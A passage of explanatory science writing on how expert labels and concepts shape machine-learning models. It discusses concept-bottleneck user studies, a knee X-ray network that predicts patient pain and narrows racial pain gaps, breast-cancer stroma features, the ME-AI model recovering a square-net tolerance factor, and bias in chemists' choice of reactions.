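| Model's prediction only | 81 | 79 |
| Prediction and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Prediction and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

In both tasks, people did better with the concepts than with no help. The differences of 2 to 4 points between using the concepts and seeing only the prediction were not statistically significant. People using the concepts also did only slightly better than the model would have done by itself on the same items.

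The concepts were most useful for emails that the model misjudged. Participants who saw only the model's prediction got 55% of these right, and those who also saw the concepts but couldn't change them got 68%. They may have noticed mistakes in the concepts and therefore distrusted the prediction.

Participants changed wrongly detected concepts more often than correct ones. The rates were 33% and 5% for sparrows, and 22% and 9% for emails, where it is harder to say whether a message conveys time pressure. Changing a concept went with better answers for sparrows (88% correct, against 79% when participants changed nothing) but not for emails.

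About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, a barely significant improvement over showing the prediction alone (p = 0.049). But people who try out the controls may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference with emails. Those who changed concepts also gave the model a lower rating on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

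The participants were not experts, so the studies cannot show whether a radiologist would benefit from correcting a model's error about a bone spur. Bogani and colleagues mention an earlier study of people with expertise in dermatology, but no group in it worked unaided or saw only the model's prediction. It therefore could not separate the value of the concepts from the value of having a model at all.

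## Knee pain: what radiologists' grades leave out

Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models predicted a radiologist's grade from the signs that radiologists use to choose it. That test favours the experts, because anything they ignore is missing from both the label and the concepts. In 2021, a team of researchers used X-rays from the same collection to train a network to predict how much pain each patient reported instead of the grade. The network picked up information about pain that the grade leaves out.

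### A scale from 1957

Kellgren and Lawrence (1957), in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis*, proposed the *Kellgren-Lawrence grade*, the 0-to-4 scale that most researchers still use to grade arthritis on X-rays. Kellgren had earlier studied rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England. The World Health Organization accepted the scale for epidemiological studies in 1961, according to Radiopaedia's *Kellgren and Lawrence system for classification of osteoarthritis*. The table paraphrases the version of the scale in Empendium's *Kellgren-Lawrence scale for radiographic classification of osteoarthritis*.

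| Grade | Bone spurs | Space between the bones | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal | None |
| 1 | Possible | Doubtful narrowing | None |
| 2 | Definite | Possible narrowing | None |
| 3 | Several, moderate | Definite narrowing | Some hardened bone, possible deformity |
| 4 | Large | Marked narrowing | Severely hardened bone, definite deformity |

The grade summarizes these signs, so a program can build it from them. In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) measure the joint space, the spurs and the hardened bone separately, then combine the measurements into a grade. They also warn that radiologists often disagree about the grade, and that a one-grade difference can change a patient's treatment.

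The grade is a poor guide to pain. Some people with badly damaged knees on X-ray feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays are in severe pain. Black patients in the United States also report more pain than white patients with the same grade. In the 2021 study, Black patients reported severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for all patients. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference among patients at four hospitals, where knee pain averaged 4.7 out of 10 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients.

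Earlier researchers had adjusted for the grade and found that most of the gap remained. They usually inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation. If so, physical therapy and surgery would do little about it. This inference assumes that the grade records everything in a knee that can cause pain.

### Training on pain instead of the grade

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. The team used data from 4,172 patients, with each observation covering one knee at one visit. Patients had answered a questionnaire about pain during movements such as straightening the knee, scored from 0 (worst) to 100. The team set aside 1,295 patients at random and used the other 2,877 to settle the whole training procedure before analyzing the held-out group.

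The network's only input was the X-ray. The team used race, income and body mass index only afterwards, to analyse the predictions, although an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes the algorithm as also evaluating them. The difference matters because the main result would mean very little if race had been an input.

The radiologists' knowledge still had a part in training. For each observation, the network minimised

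(y − ŷ)² + λ · Σⱼ (cⱼ − ĉⱼ)²

where y is the reported pain score, ŷ the network's prediction, and each cⱼ one of 19 radiologists' ratings: the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 others, covering signs such as spurs, narrowing and cysts. These ratings were auxiliary targets, not a bottleneck, so the pain prediction did not have to pass through them.

The team chose the λ that gave the best pain predictions but reported no comparison with a network trained on pain alone, so we can't tell whether the ratings helped. The experiment does show that using expert knowledge in this softer way left the network free to find something else.

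### How much of the gap the X-rays account for

The main result is how much the difference in average pain between groups changes after adjusting for how bad the knee looks. The network's score here is its predicted pain.

| Gap in pain, in points | No adjustment | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
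| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

To adjust for severity, the team fitted a linear regression of pain on a severity measure and group membership. In such a regression,

remaining gap = original gap − b · (difference in average severity between the groups)

where b is the change in pain that goes with one point of severity. In the team's regressions, b for the network's score was about 0.9. For the gap to fall by 4.5 points, the network must have rated Black patients' knees about 5 points worse on average. The grade also rated them worse, but by much less once the team had converted it to the same scale.

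If a measure of severity misses damage that is more common in one group, the pain from that damage stays in the remaining pain gap between groups, where it looks like an effect of stress or culture.

The 95% confidence intervals for the reduction in the racial gap don't overlap. They are 33 to 56% with the network's score and 3 to 16% with the grade. More than half of the gap remains after adjusting for the network's score, so causes outside the knee could still explain much of it.

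### Could the network have recognised race instead?

The network's finer scale accounts for little of its advantage over the grade. Its score can take any value, while the grade has only five. But when the team sorted the scores into five bins of the same sizes as the grades, the binned version still explained 15% of the variance in pain, compared with 16% for the full score and 10% for the grade.

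To predict pain, the network did more than reweight familiar signs (counting spurs more heavily than hardened bone, for example). Together, the 19 ratings explained 73% of the variance in the network's score, but adjusting for them left the relation between the score and pain almost unchanged (b went from 0.94 to 0.95).

Some of the other 27% may be noise, and some may reflect signs that radiologists already know. A zero in these ratings can mean that nobody recorded the sign, so a faint spur in a milder case could count as unexplained even though a radiologist asked to look for it might have seen it.

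The more serious worry is that a network could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray and predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong in the knee. The team responded that the score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education (b fell only to 0.83), and that it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group.

These checks show that the score contains more than race, but they do not show that the gap shrank for the right reason. Let D be the pain caused by damage in the knee, with the same average in both groups, and let R be 1 for Black patients and 0 for others. Suppose that

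pain = D + 10.6·R and network's score = D + 4.5·R.

Then pain = score + 6.1·R. Adjusting for the score cuts the gap from 10.6 to 6.1, as in the table, even though the groups' knees are equally damaged. The score also predicts pain perfectly within each group, so it would pass the team's check.

Retraining the network without any Black patients provided a better test. That network could not have learned from its training data that Black patients report more pain, yet its score still reduced the racial gap in pain by roughly 20%, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients reduced the gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team concluded that diverse data helped the network learn signs of painful damage that matter more in Black patients. That may well be right, but we would also expect the extra reduction if those networks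 had partly learned to recognise race. Recognising race is a less plausible explanation for the 20% reduction achieved without Black patients in the training data.

The network might also have predicted pain by recognising the site where an X-ray was taken, since patients and outcomes differed between sites. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained the same type of network on the same collection to identify the site, and it was right more than 95% of the time. The 2021 team had tested for this shortcut by training on four of the five sites and testing on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn. On average, the score reduced the racial gap by 31%, compared with 7% for the grade. The network therefore did not depend on having seen a site before, though all five sites belonged to one study.

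### The same signs with two targets

A model that predicts the grade using only the radiologists' signs loses almost no accuracy, as the knee bottlenecks showed. This is largely because the grade is defined by those signs, so we learn little about whether they capture everything important in the image.

To check their method, the 2021 team also trained the same kind of network to predict the grade. It explained 87% of the variance in the grade, whereas the pain network explained 16% of the variance in pain. Anyone comparing the two by accuracy would prefer the grade network, but even a perfect copy of the grade would account for only 9% of the racial gap in pain. No test set labelled by radiologists could reveal this problem, because the test labels would have the same omissions. Those omissions entered through the choice of what to predict, before anyone had drawn a mask or named a concept.

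When the target is pain, relying on the radiologists' signs makes predictions less accurate. The grade explained 10% of the variance in pain and the narrowing of the joint space explained 9%, compared with the network's 16%. A model that had to predict pain through the grade alone would lose those 6 percentage points however many X-rays it trained on, like the model in the two-feature calculation that could not use x₂.

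A longer list of signs would lose less information about pain. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue. In those knees, their MRI and X-ray findings together explained 16% of the variance in pain, while the network explained 20% from the X-ray alone. So radiologists can see some of the information that the grade compresses or ignores.

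Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, give a reason to think that radiologists miss even less. In another American study, of 2,756 people, they compared 36 features rated by readers with a program's measurements of bone shape and texture. The readers' features had an AUC of 0.739 for telling people with consistent knee pain from people without it, and the program's measurements had an AUC of 0.731. Combining the two gave 0.756, a difference that could be due to chance.

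This suggests that the advantage over a full set of expert ratings is smaller than the advantage over a single grade, and that it may depend on the method. It does not refute the later result, because the program used an older method than a deep network and Minciullo and colleagues did not examine racial gaps.

Experts are even less useful as guides when the model has to predict the future. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to identify the knees that would get worse within 12 months. Their AUCs were 0.58 and 0.60, and they described most of their choices as virtually random. If they had outlined the evidence for those choices, a network trained to match the outlines would have learned little about which knees would get worse.

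### A small gain for individuals

The network predicts any one person's pain poorly, so a doctor would learn more by asking the patient. The pain scores had a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so explaining 16% of the variance instead of 10% lowers the typical error only from about 15.4 points to 14.8.

A weak predictor can still explain much of a difference between groups, because individual variation largely averages out within each group. Race itself accounts for only about 6% of the variance in pain, since 16% of patients are Black and the gap is 10.6 points. A score that explains 16% of the variance could in principle account for all of that 6% or none of it.

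Some of the unexplained variance is probably noise in the pain reports, which no X-ray could predict. Minciullo and colleagues asked people about their pain three times. The readers' features had an AUC of 0.664 for the answers given at the clinic, and 0.739 among only the people who gave the same answer every time. Leaving out people with mixed answers makes the task easier, but it also removes much of the noise.

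Among patients who started with equal pain, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up. A worse score also predicted a slight worsening of the radiologists' grade, after adjusting for the starting grade. These results make it less likely that the network had learned only how different people answer questionnaires.

### Evidence without a name

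The team could not establish which features of the knee the network used. In the occlusion map they published as an example, the most influential regions were in and around the joint of the correct knee, which is reassuring because the network could have relied on hospital markers or other artefacts. But the map shows only where the evidence is, so a radiologist can't learn from it what to look for there. Similarly, a biologist could not learn from the leaf maps how the network recognised an infected leaf without spots.

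*Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* describes an attempt to name such features on MRI scans. A radiologist examined the regions that a network's saliency maps highlighted in 421 knees and recorded the abnormality in each. Fluid or inflammation in the joint (30.9%) and cartilage loss (30.6%) were the most common. The method is sensible but poorly suited to finding a blind spot, because a radiologist can only record abnormalities that already have names.

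It is also hard to argue about causes without a named feature. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the team assumed the cause was inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The team's published conclusion was fairly cautious, that the results suggest much of the pain comes from within the knee. Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, went further when he told Stanford HAI, "The pain is in the knee." Something in the image is associated with pain, but the image may partly show the effects of pain, since people in pain may stand differently for an X-ray or lose bone and muscle because they move less.

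The team suggested that the grade misses causes of pain in Black patients because its inventors developed it on white British people. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) complicates this explanation. It covered 3,021 people from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States whose two knees hurt to different degrees. In every group, the knee with the higher grade tended to hurt more. Compared with a grade 0 knee, a grade 2 knee had 3.5 times the odds of frequent pain among African-Americans and 3.7 times among white Americans.

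So the grade does track pain in Black patients. Comparing two knees of the same person removes the effects of stress, income and anything else the knees share, so the result is strong evidence that the grade measures something real. For the same reason, the comparison can't explain why two people with the same grade report different amounts of pain. The grade can be valid in every group and still omit damage that is more common in one of them.

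### Other hospitals

The researchers acknowledged that their result needed testing in independent populations. *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction* (Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later work. It predicted pain from 33,138 knee images in the Emory collection, with a typical error of about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Errors were similar across racial groups, but the paper did not report whether the predictions accounted for more of the racial gap than the grade did, which is the result that needs replicating. The Emory collection would suit such a test because 40% of its 83,011 patients are Black and it includes pain scores from ordinary care.

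Networks trained on the Osteoarthritis Initiative's X-rays may work less well on other X-rays, because the Initiative's images came from a research study that positioned knees in a standard way. *KneeFS-Net* (2026) describes a network trained on these images to predict the radiologists' grade. Its agreement with radiologists mostly held up at one hospital in Bangladesh, but was lower on more varied routine images from several districts. Further training on images from the new setting, including a limited number with grades, largely restored its performance. A network that predicts pain from subtler evidence could be more affected by such differences between images.

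These grades matter in practice because surgeons tend to operate on knees that look bad. The 2021 team simulated a rule that considers a knee for replacement if the patient has severe pain and the grade is at least 3, and 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When the team replaced the grade with the network's score, setting the cutoff so that the same number of knees counted as severe overall, 22% of them qualified. The team called this analysis speculative because they had no record of how surgeons made their decisions and no evidence that the additional patients would benefit.

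Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, show how closely surgery follows the grade in the Emory records. They used a program to sort 20,030 patients into groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 39% of the total but 54% of the group whose pain was far worse than their X-rays suggested. A grade one standard deviation higher doubled the rate of knee replacement, while pain one standard deviation worse raised it by only 5%, which could be chance. (The pain figure is probably too low, because the analysis also adjusted for the groups, which themselves depend on pain.)

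With grade, pain, age, sex and group held equal, white patients had knee replacements at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients. The records do not include insurance, income or patients' preferences, so we can't attribute the entire gap to the grade. But if doctors give the grade this much weight, whatever it leaves out affects who gets treated.

### The tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists have a similar scale for breast cancer. They grade a tumour under the microscope by how well its cells form tubes, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. These are all properties of the cancer cells, so the grade ignores the stroma, the connective tissue around them.

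*Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011) trained a model to predict patients' survival instead of the pathologists' grade. A program measured 6,642 features of the cancer cells and the stroma, and the researchers built the model from them. The model's score was associated with survival among 248 patients from the Netherlands and, in a separate test, among 328 from Vancouver. Three of the model's stromal features were more strongly associated with survival than its cancer-cell features were.

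Expert knowledge helped here too, since the program had learned to distinguish cancer cells from stroma using examples that people had labelled. The labels identified the tissues but did not indicate which one mattered. A mask that followed the grading rules by marking only the cancer cells as relevant would have hidden the stroma.

*A population-level digital histologic biomarker for enhanced prognosis of invasive breast cancer* (Amgad, Hodge and colleagues, 2024) later supported the finding on a larger scale, using a score built from measurements of cancer cells, stroma and immune cells. The score predicted survival better than pathologists' grades did in three independent groups of patients, largely because of the stromal and immune features. Both breast cancer models use features that researchers defined beforehand, so a pathologist can examine the same features on another slide. The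 knee network produces a score without identifying any new sign that radiologists could look for.

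## Inorganic crystals: a chemist's rule of thumb and the habits of chemists

The makers of the knee network could not name the evidence it used. A chemistry project instead tried to turn chemists' intuition about crystals into formulas that anyone can check. The researchers trained a model, ME-AI, on compounds that chemists had selected and labelled, and it recovered a rule of thumb that the chemists already had. Other experiments have found that chemists' choices of what to try are a poor guide to what works.

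### A ratio of two distances

Electrons in a solid can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands. In an insulator, a gap separates the filled bands from the empty ones, so the electrons cannot easily move. Metals and semimetals have no such gap, but a semimetal has almost no electron states at the energy where the filled ones end. In a *topological semimetal*, two bands cross near that energy and swap their usual order beyond the crossing. Graphene, a single sheet of carbon atoms, is the simplest example. Electrons move through some of these materials extremely easily, and researchers have suggested using them in ultra-fast optical switches.

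Some topological semimetals are *square-net* materials, crystals in which flat layers of atoms on a square grid alternate with layers of other atoms. Identifying them normally takes a detailed calculation of the bands. Klemenz, Hay and colleagues (2020), in *The role of delocalized chemical bonding in square-net-based topological semimetals*, proposed a much quicker test, the *tolerance factor*:

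t = d_sq / d_nn

Here d_sq is the distance between neighbouring atoms in the net, and d_nn is the distance from a net atom to the nearest atom in another layer. If the net atoms are 2.5 ångströms apart and the next layer is 2.8 ångströms away, t is 0.89. An earlier review, *Topological Semimetals in Square-Net Materials* (Klemenz, Lei and Schoop, 2018), used the same two distances to sort one group of these crystals.

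A small t means the net atoms are close to one another and fairly isolated from the layers above and below. If each net atom has about six outer electrons, the atoms can form *hypervalent* bonds, which spread electrons over more than two atoms. These bonds leave some of the net's bands half full. The net's repeating unit contains two atoms, which folds the bands so that they cross. With six electrons per atom, the crossing is at the right energy.

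Klemenz and colleagues expect a topological semimetal when t is at most 0.95 and treat values between 0.95 and 1.05 as ambiguous. In the best-studied family of square-net crystals, most compounds have a t either around 1.2 or just under 0.95, so the rule separates them cleanly. They then applied it to a less familiar group of 379 compounds, and 165 passed. Among the compounds with calculated bands in a public database, t was below 1 for all those with the square-net pattern and above 1 for all those with a gap. Across all the structures they examined, they used the rule to identify more than 300 new candidates. The rule needs only atomic positions, so chemists can also use it on disordered crystals that large computer searches leave out.

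Crystals built like CaBe₂Ge₂ are a known exception to the rule. They can show the familiar band pattern, even though the lowest t in that family is 1.08. Klemenz and colleagues explain that the net in these crystals interacts with the atoms around it, so a different bonding pattern matters, and they expect to need other ratios for it.

### Recovering the rule with ME-AI

Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery*, wanted to "bottle" the intuition behind rules like this one. They described 879 square-net compounds with 12 features. Nine describe how readily the elements' atoms take up an electron, how strongly they attract shared electrons (their *electronegativity*), and how many outer electrons they have. The tenth is an estimate of the net atom's size, and the last two are d_sq and d_nn.

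Chemists labelled each compound by eye, judging whether its band diagram resembled the pattern expected of an ideal square net. If nobody had published a diagram, they went by similar compounds. The tacit heuristic is the judgement that a messy diagram "looks like" a square net, which, unlike the tolerance factor, had not been written as a formula.

ME-AI is a *Gaussian process*, a model that predicts a compound's label from the labels of compounds that resemble it. It measures the resemblance between two compounds with features x and x′ as

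σ² · exp[−½ (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)]

where M is a 12×12 table of numbers that the model learns, and σ² sets the overall scale. Each number on the diagonal of M determines how much a difference in one feature counts. The numbers off the diagonal show which features act together.

As an invented example, suppose M has 100 on the diagonal for each of two features and −90 for the pair, and all features run from 0 to 1. If one compound is higher than another by 0.2 on both features, the exponent is −½(4 + 4 − 7.2) = −0.4, and the resemblance is 67% of its maximum. If it is 0.2 higher on one feature and 0.2 lower on the other, the exponent is −½(4 + 4 + 7.2) = −7.6, and the resemblance is almost zero. The model therefore responds little when both features rise together but strongly when one rises relative to the other, which is roughly how a ratio behaves. A large positive number for the pair would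 suggest a product instead.

Training finds the M that makes the chemists' labels most probable, with a built-in penalty for complexity. The trained model classified about 98% of the compounds correctly. Five of the 66 possible pairs of features stood out in M, and Liu and colleagues turned each into a descriptor.

| Descriptor | Value in most topological semimetals | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
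| d_sq / d_nn (the tolerance factor) | Small | Distances |
| d_sq / size of net atom | Small | Distance and element |
| Electronegativity of net atom / d_sq | Intermediate | Distance and element |
| Electronegativity of net atom × d_nn | Intermediate | Distance and element |
| Electronegativity × size of net atom | Intermediate | Element only |

The second descriptor separated the two classes slightly better than the tolerance factor. It compares the actual spacing of the net atoms with the spacing expected from their size, so a small value is a sign that they have bonded. Liu and colleagues interpret the other three as signs of hypervalent bonding, which favours elements of intermediate size and electronegativity. The last descriptor can be calculated for each element from the periodic table. The elements in its favourable range lie near the *Zintl line*, a boundary that chemists have long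 used to predict which elements will form covalent bonds.

Klemenz and colleagues had already argued at length in 2020 for the link between hypervalent bonds and topological semimetals that Liu and colleagues present as new. Klemenz and Leslie Schoop worked on both papers. The four extra descriptors are new formulas, but the people who supplied the data already knew the chemical idea behind them.

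The model also helped find labelling mistakes. When Liu and colleagues plotted the tolerance factor against the element-only descriptor, 44 compounds fell on the wrong side of the boundary. They recalculated the bands for 29 of these and reconsidered the other 15, all alloys, by comparing them with similar pure compounds. The main text reports 48 corrected labels, four more than the number of outliers. In nearly all of these cases, the chemists had wrongly labelled the compound as topological.

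However, this check could find only labelling errors that disagreed with the descriptors. If a chemist's wrong label fitted the pattern, nobody looked at it again. Correcting only the errors that broke the pattern was bound to make the two classes separate more cleanly, so the cleaner plot is not extra evidence for the descriptors.

### What the chemists had already supplied

Recovering the tolerance factor is a sensible check that the method works, but weak evidence that it can discover anything. Both distances were among the 12 features, and the compounds came largely from a collection that Klemenz and colleagues had compiled for their paper on the rule. The labels recorded how closely each band diagram resembled the ideal square net, which is what the tolerance factor was designed to detect.

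The model had to pick the right pair out of 66 without being given the ratio. But M measures differences between features, not ratios, so a large negative number for d_sq and d_nn would fit a weighted difference of the two distances about as well as it fits their ratio. The researchers chose to write the relationship as a ratio, and they already knew which ratio to expect.

Liu and colleagues also narrowed the data after seeing early results. The first few training runs, on all the compounds, found no strong correlations. They then grouped the compounds by structure and trained on 861 of them, leaving out 18. The omitted compounds included the CaBe₂Ge₂ type, the known exception to the tolerance factor. Liu and colleagues say these entries had labeling errors, which may be a good reason to drop them. Still, the model recovered the rule from data that excluded its known exception.

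The biologist in the sugar beet study ruled out the background but let the network use anything in the leaf. The chemists instead reduced each crystal to 12 numbers before training began, so ME-AI cannot identify any other property that matters.

Liu and colleagues argue that models should learn from measurements because large-scale calculations are often inaccurate. The distances in their data come from measured crystals, but the corrections and many of the labels are based on calculated bands. A shared error in those calculations would affect the labels, the descriptors and the check on both.

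A stronger test would be to predict a topological semimetal that nobody had suspected, grow the crystal and measure its electronic structure. The 2023 paper does not report one. Klemenz and colleagues came a little closer when they used the original rule to pick out LaZn₀.₅Sb₂, a compound with randomly missing zinc atoms. They calculated that its bands had the expected crossings, grew crystals and confirmed that it conducts like a metal, though many ordinary materials do too.

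In a later journal version of the ME-AI paper, a model trained only on square-net compounds correctly classified topological insulators from another family, those with the rock-salt structure. This is better evidence than recovering the tolerance factor, because the chemists had not built the rule around those crystals, but the correct classifications were already known.

Models trained on broader collections single out different features. *Machine learning on multiple topological materials datasets* (He, De Breuck and colleagues, 2025) trained models to tell topological materials from ordinary insulators. The most important features included how tightly the atoms pack together and the share of outer electrons that are p electrons, the kind that make up the crossing bands in a square net. The two results are compatible, but the tolerance factor seems to be a rule for one family of crystals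 that experts chose because they understood it well.

### Eighteen expert features against fifty rules

*Compiling Chemical Knowledge into Executable Descriptors for Materials Prediction* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of features for predicting whether a proposed crystal can be made, a problem that experts understand less completely. Before seeing any results, a domain expert picked 18 features from a list of 71 and gave written chemical reasons. For the second set, Choi and colleagues asked a language model 1,000 times for ten rules that might indicate whether a crystal can be made, and grouped the 10,000 answers into 50 rules. A second language model turned each rule into a small program that calculates one number for a crystal. The same kind of learning algorithm then used either the expert's 18 features or the 50 numbers from the rules.

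| F1 for predicting whether a crystal can be made | Expert's 18 features | 50 generated rules |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals like those in training | 0.834 | 0.856 |
| Crystals with larger repeating units | 0.384 | 0.420 |
| Chemical families left out of training | 0.373 | 0.537 |

The expert's features did almost as well as the generated rules on familiar crystals but much worse on new chemical families, and the generated rules did better in all eight families tested. How often the language model generated a rule was not significantly related to how useful the rule was. Some rarely generated rules contributed a lot, which suggests that the considerations people write about most are not always the most predictive.

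The comparison is not entirely fair to the expert. The most important of the 50 numbers was a crystal's energy above that of the most stable alternative, which comes from a separate calculation. The expert apparently could not have chosen this number, because the expert's list contained only features derived from composition and structure. Some of the gap may therefore come from this extra information, and some from having 50 numbers instead of 18.

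Expert features did better when data were scarce and the expert knew the mechanism. Choi and colleagues had only 503 compounds for predicting how well ions move through a solid, and 18 manually selected features outperformed the generated ones. They had almost 100,000 compounds for predicting the energy released when a crystal forms. On that task, the two sets of features performed about equally on familiar crystals (average errors of 0.131 and 0.130 electronvolts per atom), but the generated features again did better on new families. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a restriction helps most when there are few examples.

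The labels have a weakness that no choice of features can fix. A crystal counts as a success if someone has reported making it. The rest are unreported, and chemists may never have tried to make many of them. A model trained on these labels therefore learns partly what is chemically possible and partly what chemists like to work on.

### Popular ingredients

*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) measured how strong those preferences are in work on metal oxides that form around *amines*, organic molecules containing nitrogen. Different amines produce different crystals, so chemists looking for new crystals have good reason to vary the amines. Yet in a database of 5,010 published structures, the most popular 17% of the 415 amines accounted for 79% of the structures.

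To test whether popular amines work better, Jia and colleagues took 55 amines that are easy to buy and similar in cost, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare in the database or absent from it. They planned ten reactions for each amine and carried out 548, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random. The students who ran the reactions and scored the crystals did not know which amines were popular.

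At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the other 28 (75%). The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26), but the result does not support the idea that popular amines work better. Jia and colleagues conclude that chemists keep using what they or others have used before. They do not claim to know the psychological reason, which might be, for example, that people find symmetrical molecules more attractive or easier to remember.

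The group's own notebooks showed the same habit. In 557 earlier reactions, three students had worked almost entirely at pH 8, the value in the first published recipe. The choice had some justification, because higher pH improved the chances of success. But the random reactions also produced crystals over a wide range of pH, which no one could have learned from the notebooks.

Jia and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a reaction would give a good crystal. They trained some models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and others on 370 random reactions. Both training sets contained the same 37 amines, so only the reaction conditions differed. They tested the models on 110 new random reactions with 11 other amines and reported the best type of model for each training set.

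| | Trained on people's choices | Trained on random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Share of successful reactions found | 46% | 85% |

Only 41 of the test reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on people's choices did barely better. The two models disagreed on 23 reactions. The model trained on people's choices predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong on 16 of them.

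This test favours random training data because the researchers also drew the test reactions at random. A chemist who wanted predictions only near pH 8 might have seen less of a difference. But a chemist looking for new crystals needs predictions across the wider range, and any unusual recipe is a distribution shift for a model trained on people's habits.

A follow-up experiment gave more balanced results. Jia and colleagues ran 100 more reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other did not. For the two amines where both models suggested such reactions, those from the model trained on people's choices worked slightly more often (16 of 20, against 12 of 20). For six other amines, only the model trained on random choices suggested any. Fewer than half of those reactions worked, but each of the six amines gave at least one good crystal. The model trained on people's choices was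 thus reliable within a narrow range but missed most of the successful reactions outside it.

Chemists' habits in choosing reactions also kept a model from learning that some properties of the amines matter. When Jia and colleagues removed the information about six of these properties, such as whether the molecule contains rings, the model trained on random reactions became less accurate, but the model trained on reactions people had chosen did not. The data themselves thus contain an expert blind spot, as do radiologists' grades, which leave out some causes of knee pain.

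The random experiments still relied on chemists' expertise. They limited the amounts of reagents, because too little acid would leave the amines in the wrong form and excess amine would not dissolve. They also centred the random draws on the published recipe. A chemist can state and check the physical reasons for these limits, whereas the preference for particular amines had no such reason.

### A laboratory loop that starts from the literature

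Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing like a chemist*, tried to automate the whole routine chemists use to learn how to make a new material. They began by reading their own laboratory's records of an earlier synthesis. Researchers had started from experience and analogy, looked at each result, adjusted the recipe and tried again. The automated version has a part for each of these steps, though people still prepare the films.

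The target was Rb₃BiI₆, a compound of rubidium, bismuth and iodine for which the researchers had found no earlier report of a synthesis. A small language model processed papers on related compounds and produced a range for each of five settings (such as the spinning speed and the heating temperature), along with 12 starting recipes. Images from a camera that records many wavelengths of light were then used to score each film on how much of the glass it covered, how even it was and how pure it appeared. An optimisation program used the scores to choose the recipes for each of three more rounds.

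The comparison used the same camera and optimisation program, but its 12 starting recipes were spread evenly over the ranges laboratories commonly use for this technique. Each recipe was made three times, giving 36 films per method in the first round. Of the films from the literature-based recipes, 9 were *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other film matched them on every score and beat them on at least one. Only 3 of the films from the evenly spread recipes were. The literature-based method kept its lead through the later rounds and ended with the best single film.

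The result is less certain than it looks from the threefold difference. The nine best films could have come from as few as three recipes, because each recipe was made in three copies, and copies are not independent successes. Sheng and colleagues ran each method only once and acknowledge that they cannot separate the advantage from luck. The language model chose both the ranges and the recipes within them. Spreading 12 recipes evenly over the narrower ranges might have worked just as well, but they did not try it.

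The researchers did not compare the loop with a human chemist either. Starting from the literature probably beats starting from almost nothing, but the experiment does not show that the loop matches the chemists' skill it imitates. The researchers also call their identification of the loop's product provisional. X-ray measurements fit the expected crystal, with traces of a known impurity, but the researchers had not ruled out some other compounds of the same elements.

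Sheng and colleagues describe their method as keeping tacit human knowledge in the loop, but they note that chemists rarely report failed attempts or the reasons for each adjustment in their papers. The language model learned about these syntheses from papers, so it could pick up the temperatures chemists published but not why they abandoned others. The notebooks that Sheng and colleagues examined held more of that knowledge, but the researchers used them to design the loop rather than to choose the recipes.

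Published recipes can still be a good place to start. With only 12 recipes to cover five settings, most of a wide range goes unexplored anyway, so narrowing it loses little if good films lie inside the narrower range. If they lie outside, the optimisation program would miss them, because it searched only within the ranges it was given. If those ranges came from habits like the preference for pH 8, more rounds of feedback would not have widened them.
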